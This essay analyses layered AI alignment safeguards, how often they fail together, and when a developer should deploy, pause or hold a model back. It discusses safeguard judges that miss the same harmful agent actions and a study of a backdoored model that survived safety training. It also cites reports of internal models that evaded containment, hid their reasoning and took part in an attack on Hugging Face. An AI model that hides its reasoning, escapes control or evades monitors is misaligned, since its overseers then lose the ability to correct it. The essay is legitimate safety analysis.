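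### A flaw that defeats every layer

A simple model shows how much a shared flaw matters. Let c be the probability that some flaw defeats every layer at once. If there is no such flaw, each of n layers fails independently with probability q, so all of them fail with probability qⁿ. The total probability of failure is

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider. It uses a formula of the same form for two safety barriers and warns that even a small common cause can dominate the result. The next table sets q at 0.1.

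| Layers | No shared flaw | c = 0.01 | c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

When c is 0.05, going from one layer to three cuts the risk by almost two thirds, but no number of layers brings it below 0.05. With three layers, the shared flaw accounts for about 98% of the remaining risk, so a fourth layer would lower the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while halving c would nearly halve it. To reach a total risk of 1% with three such layers, a developer has to reduce c to about 0.9%.

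This floor is the bad-lot problem applied to combinations. A developer who layers proposals doesn't have to pick the right one from the list, so mistakes in the ranking do less damage. But if every proposal on the list depends on the same false assumption, the combination fails too. In his argument about the sharp left turn, Soares claims that such an assumption exists. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that Soares is right and that the turn would defeat every layer of a particular plan should set c to at least 0.2 for that plan.

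*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), an early essay in favour of layering, concedes that independence may be its weakest assumption, because a powerful misaligned system might break all the layers at once, but argues that the system wouldn't know exactly which defences people had put in place. Secrecy could help against a system actively looking for a way through. It wouldn't protect against an honest mistake that affects every layer, such as a wrong belief about how training generalizes. Secrecy may also be hard to maintain, since companies publish many of their methods and now use AI agents for some of their alignment research.

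### Choosing a second layer

If a developer already has a leading proposal, the value of adding a second depends on how often the second works when the first fails. The second proposal's overall reliability can be a poor guide to this.

Suppose the top-ranked proposal fails 10% of the time. The runner-up fails 12% of the time, but it resembles the leader and fails in 80% of the cases where the leader does, so adding it as a second layer only lowers the risk from 10% to 8%. A much lower-ranked proposal fails 40% of the time, but independently of the leader, so adding it instead lowers the risk to 4%. This makes it a much better second layer than the runner-up, even though it would be a much worse choice on its own.

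Dung and Mai likewise think research should often favour methods that fail in unusual ways over methods that fail less. An ordinary ranking scores each proposal separately, so it doesn't show the advantage of unusual failures.

### Tests of layered safeguards

Software engineers have found that programs developed separately can still fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents and also found substantial common failure. Diversity among the versions helped,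 but their failures were still far from independent.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured whether safeguards that check AI agents' actions fail together. It tested five safeguards on 560 actions that should be blocked, such as deleting a company's live database. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the other four were AI judges, three of them Anthropic models.

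Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, about 1.1% of actions would get past both, but 5.2% did. The rules missed more on their own (13.4%), but only 1.3% of actions got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

The common-cause model fits the two judges if c is about 5% and q is about 6%. With those values, it predicts that adding a third judge of the same kind would hardly help, and the joint miss rate would be just under 5%. In Yang's data, the three Anthropic judges all missed the same 26 of the 560 actions, or 4.6%. The rules combined with any one of these judges missed between 7 and 10 actions.

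A second comparison supports the point about lower-ranked proposals. Yang took each possible trio of judges and added either the fourth judge or the rules. The rules were slightly less accurate than the average judge, but across the four trios they caught a total of 86 actions that the trios had let through, while the fourth judge caught 22. These counts don't treat referring an action to a human as stopping it. Yang also tried an extra set of rules, which cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing further that the trios had missed.

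These figures don't prove that rules and judges fail independently, and Yang doesn't claim that they do. The rules missed 53% of cases from unfamiliar areas. No one adapted their actions to evade the safeguards, as a capable misaligned system might. Some of the judges' shared errors also came from actions that are hard to assess. Yang estimates that share at anywhere from about a third to over 60%, depending on the method. Hard cases still matter to a developer because several layers fail on them, whether or not the layers share a mechanism.

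Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small open models against deliberate attempts to get past them. The safeguards didn't fail independently, and none of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone. Estimates based on measuring each safeguard separately made the combinations look safer than they were. On one model, the full set also refused 83% of a sample of harmless requests, although no single safeguard refused more than 39%.

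All these studies concern programs or safeguards around a finished system, so they provide little direct evidence about debate or Scientist AI. For some evidence on training methods, Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave whenever its instructions contain a certain trigger. Learning from human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and training on attempts to provoke bad behaviour could together fail to remove it. All three methods change a model in response to behaviour that people can find, so hidden behaviour is a plausible common cause of their failure.

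Researchers could test whether two alignment methods fail on the same models by using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to be misaligned. They could apply each method separately to copies of the same 200 models and record which ones it fails to correct. If each method fails on 20 models and the failures are independent, about two should be shared. Finding 12 would be a clear warning that the methods tend to fail together. Researchers would also need to apply both methods to the same copy, because one might undo the other's corrections. Few shared failures would be encouraging, but only for the kinds of misalignment that researchers know how to create.

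## Choosing what to do when no proposal may be adequate

Researchers and developers must act even if every alignment proposal may fail. One can reply to the bad-lot objection in the same way, by saying that we must choose among the hypotheses we have and so should choose the best. Van Fraassen calls this reply force majeure, a legal term for circumstances beyond anyone's control. He answers that having to act on the best available option doesn't force us to believe that it is a good one.

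If a ship is sinking and all its lifeboats leak, the passengers should take the one that leaks least, but having to choose doesn't make that boat any more likely to reach the shore.

Van Fraassen thinks rationality is "a concept of permission rather than compulsion", and he doesn't ask people to wait for certainty. He compares forming an opinion to starting a career or joining a revolution, which can be brave or foolish without breaking a rule of logic. So a researcher may reasonably commit to debate before the evidence is in, but that commitment isn't evidence that debate will work.

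Researchers with a budget have to choose, because leaving the money unspent is also a choice. They can decide what to work on by comparing proposals, since a proposal may be worth investigating even if it will probably fail. A developer can usually decline to deploy a system, and so needs to know how likely the proposal for aligning that system is to be adequate, as well as how it ranks against the others.

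### Raising the odds at several levels of difficulty

In the essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, offers a way to compare research projects. Carlsmith separates the problem profile from the competence profile. The problem profile is what alignment turns out to be like, including whether ordinary training tends to produce systems that scheme against their developers, and nobody controls it. The competence profile is how well people respond, which they can improve.

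P(avoiding failure) = the sum, over all problem profiles, of P(profile) × P(avoiding failure given that profile)

Carlsmith thinks people should do whatever raises this total most. They don't have to guarantee success in the worst case, which may be very hard and a poor use of the next dollar. The table compares two projects using invented figures.

| Difficulty | Probability | Chance of avoiding failure now | With project A | With project B |
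|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 90% | 92% | 90% |
| Medium | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hard | 20% | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Overall | | 53% | 62% | 57% |

Project A is the better investment here, although it doesn't help in the hard case. Someone who agrees with Soares about the sharp left turn might assign 60% probability to the hard case and 20% to each of the others. Project B would then add 12 percentage points and project A only about 4.

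Carlsmith doesn't want researchers to give up on the case where the problem is extremely hard. He calls that case "disturbingly plausible" and complains that many approaches seem to amount to a plan to die if it turns out to be true.

This is a good argument for funding proposals that fail in different circumstances, and for paying some people to look for new ones. A 2022 forum post, *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, makes the second point by imagining a researcher who is 99% sure their own approach will fail but still advises everyone to keep working on it. The post was aimed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works. Besides technical alignment, it lists three routes that it describes as having a small chance of working: persuading much of the field to work on safety, finding a simple specification of human values, and getting countries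 to agree to build many narrow systems instead of a general one.

One commenter replied that the institute had looked for alternatives and found them just as hopeless. The commenter argued that governments can't even ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and that this should be easier than banning advanced AI. The post's author answered that the community had put little effort into either ban, and doubted that a single argument could rule out everything people might try in governance. That doubt seems right, and it reflects the same catch-all problem, applied to policies.

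Variety has a drawback, though. Another commenter pointed out that policies suited to a hard problem, such as a global system for shutting down AI research, may work against policies suited to an easy one.

### A threshold for deployment

Suppose a developer can deploy a system or wait. Let p be the probability that the proposal for making it safe is adequate, B the amount that success gains over waiting, and L the amount that failure loses. If waiting has a value of zero, then

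Expected value of deploying = pB − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if

p > L / (L + B)

If failure would lose 99 times as much as success would gain, the threshold is a 99% chance of being adequate. A proposal with a 60% chance falls far short of that, even if its nearest rival has a 10% chance, because the threshold doesn't depend on how the proposals rank.

The threshold drops if an inadequate proposal doesn't always cause the catastrophe. Suppose it does so one time in ten and otherwise delivers the usual benefit. The average loss from an inadequate proposal is then 0.1 × 99B − 0.9 × B = 9B, and the threshold is 0.9.

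People who disagree about pausing AI development often disagree about how much harm waiting would do. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), a writer using the name wolajacy argues that investors would lose confidence during a pause, that restarting would be difficult, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long, because people won't forget about something so valuable. She considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little.

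The threshold depends heavily on what waiting leads to. Suppose success is worth 1,000, catastrophe −1,000, and a future without superintelligence 0. If waiting means never getting superintelligence, L and B are both 1,000 and the threshold is 0.5. If waiting leads to a safe system later and the delay loses only 1% of the benefit, waiting is worth 990, so L is 1,990, B is 10, and the threshold is 0.995. Grace's view seems more plausible for a pause of months or a few years, but wolajacy's argument is stronger if a pause has no stated conditions for ending.

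### When a rival would deploy something worse

According to the race argument, competition can excuse a developer for deploying without a proposal that is likely to be adequate. Suppose a developer's proposal has a 30% chance of being adequate, a rival's has a 10% chance, and the rival will certainly deploy unless the developer does so first. Deploying then gives a 30% chance of a good outcome, and refusing gives 10%, so the developer should deploy even though its proposal will probably fail. If those are the only options, comparing the proposals is enough to decide, because waiting is no longer safe.

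Anthropic has used a related argument against pausing alone. Stephen Downes's 2026 commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier* reproduces a company statement that a pause by one lab would "change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. In the essay itself, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that not building the technology either gives up its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless.

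Roger Dearnaley puts numbers on this reasoning in a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If the chance of a good outcome is about 80% when your company moves quickly, and only about 60% when anyone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. These numbers illustrate how Anthropic might be thinking, and the company hasn't endorsed them.

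The race argument depends on the first deployment stopping the second. If the rival deploys anyway, and a failure by either company is enough for a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, assuming independence. If the first company had refused to deploy, the chance would have been 60%. A developer who uses the race argument therefore has to explain how deploying first would keep the rival's system from doing harm.

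The choice also depends on the probability r that the rival deploys. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 95% if both companies hold back. Refusing then gives a chance of 0.6r + 0.95(1 − r), which equals 80% when r is about 0.43. If r is lower than that, the developer should refuse.

A developer's own decisions can change r. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) grants that being ahead accelerates the field. He says Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy aims to get competitors to copy good practices, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in that practice.

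In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others to race too, and that the standard of safety at the "top" is still far too low. This is the bad-lot objection applied to companies. Even if Anthropic were the most careful developer and raised all the others to its level, none of them might be careful enough.

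Two companies can also use the race argument against each other, each believing its own method is safer, although at most one of them is right.

### What the choice between two racers leaves out

"Either we deploy or someone worse does" gives only two options and may omit others, just as a list of proposals may. Developers might also delay, agree with their rivals to slow down, or build less capable systems. They should make sure none of these alternatives is feasible before choosing among proposals that may all be inadequate.

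Carlsmith's essay counts giving up some of the benefits of superintelligence as a way to avoid failure. It compares AI development to an expedition through a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight for finding it, and "capability restraint" is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. Carlsmith also lists intermediate goals that would make the rest of the journey easier, including a global pause, AI systems that can do research and are safe to use but well short of superintelligence, and a ban on autonomous general agents that still allows AI tools.

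Restraint can help a lot in the hard case from the earlier table. Suppose people would recognise a hard problem 80% of the time, and every developer would then stop. The chance of avoiding failure in that case would rise from 5% to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 81%. The overall chance would rise from 53% to 68%, more than either research project achieves. But it is hard to get every developer to stop, which is why the race argument is strong.

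### Slowing down

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, the company had decided to hold its next generation of models to a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

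Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay may last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

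Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because the delay holds up only the training run, while the rest of the company's research continues.

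The same group has estimated the effect of stronger measures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose that companies shift computing power from making models more capable to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
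| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 | An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI | About a year |

Anthropic is trying the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The estimates for both waiting periods assume companies keep using them throughout the period of fastest progress. All four figures come from modelling by one group, which favours a much longer slowdown, so the differences between the rows are probably more reliable than the numbers themselves. Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use that year to set up a more lasting policy.

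The two-to-three-day figure also leaves out whatever the safety work achieves. If L is 99 times B and a delay raises the chance that a proposal is adequate by one percentage point, the expected value of deploying rises by 0.01 × (L + B), which equals B. A small improvement in safety can be worth as much as the whole benefit of success. Six weeks may or may not produce such an improvement, and moving more than 100 people to the work may matter more than the date.

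Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how real the delay was. One asked whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors didn't seem to mind. One morning's trading is weak evidence against the idea that share prices always fall when a company is cautious.

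Lifland wants to go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. Amodei considers stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That condition is weak because someone can believe that safe AI is possible while thinking that no existing proposal comes near the threshold for deployment.

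In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects to a pause because development might resume from a worse position. Leicht is more open to slowing down, but complains that nobody has settled what "pacing" means, so supporters and critics often argue about different policies.

### Keeping models inside the company

A developer can also finish a model and not release it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the debates about these models. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed,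 while others want the companies to stop training new models.

Staff have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

The sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't say how many of their colleagues disagree, so the report is better evidence that serious doubts exist than of how common they are. Still, the sources know the models far better than outsiders do. If they doubt that the available safeguards are adequate, a favourable comparison with another company's safeguards shouldn't reassure anyone.

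Anthropic is right that keeping a model secret doesn't make it safe. Secrecy makes the model harder for criminals to misuse, but does little to stop it from sabotaging research or escaping. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Internal use can also speed up development of the next generation of models, which is why the waiting periods apply to a company's own research.

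### Legal limits

Laws could weaken the race argument by holding back rivals as well. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) cites an open letter in which over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. Amodei now proposes mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, as well as independent evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

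David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks companies can't provide this kind of restraint themselves. His *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's September essay, which compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf points out that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei's worries hadn't led Anthropic to delay its stock market listing.

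A legal limit still needs a test that regulators can apply. A popular proposal would write the threshold into law by requiring a convincing safety case before deployment. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. A strict regulator would therefore have to reject every such model. Westover expects that commercial pressure and unclear standards would instead lead regulators to approve dangerous ones. Westover also compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the car may slow less quickly than the driver expected. Blocking deployments also wouldn't prevent people from stealing a company's discoveries and using them to do harm.

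A cap on computing power avoids this difficulty, because an auditor can check how much a company uses without judging whether its models are safe. The cap would slow a company with an adequate proposal as much as one without, but that seems acceptable while nobody can reliably tell the two apart.

National laws don't bind foreign rivals, but such laws may still slow those rivals down. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. A rival's progress here depends partly on the leader's, though people who make the race argument usually assume it doesn't.

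This would gain only limited time. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so would probably require an agreement with China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.
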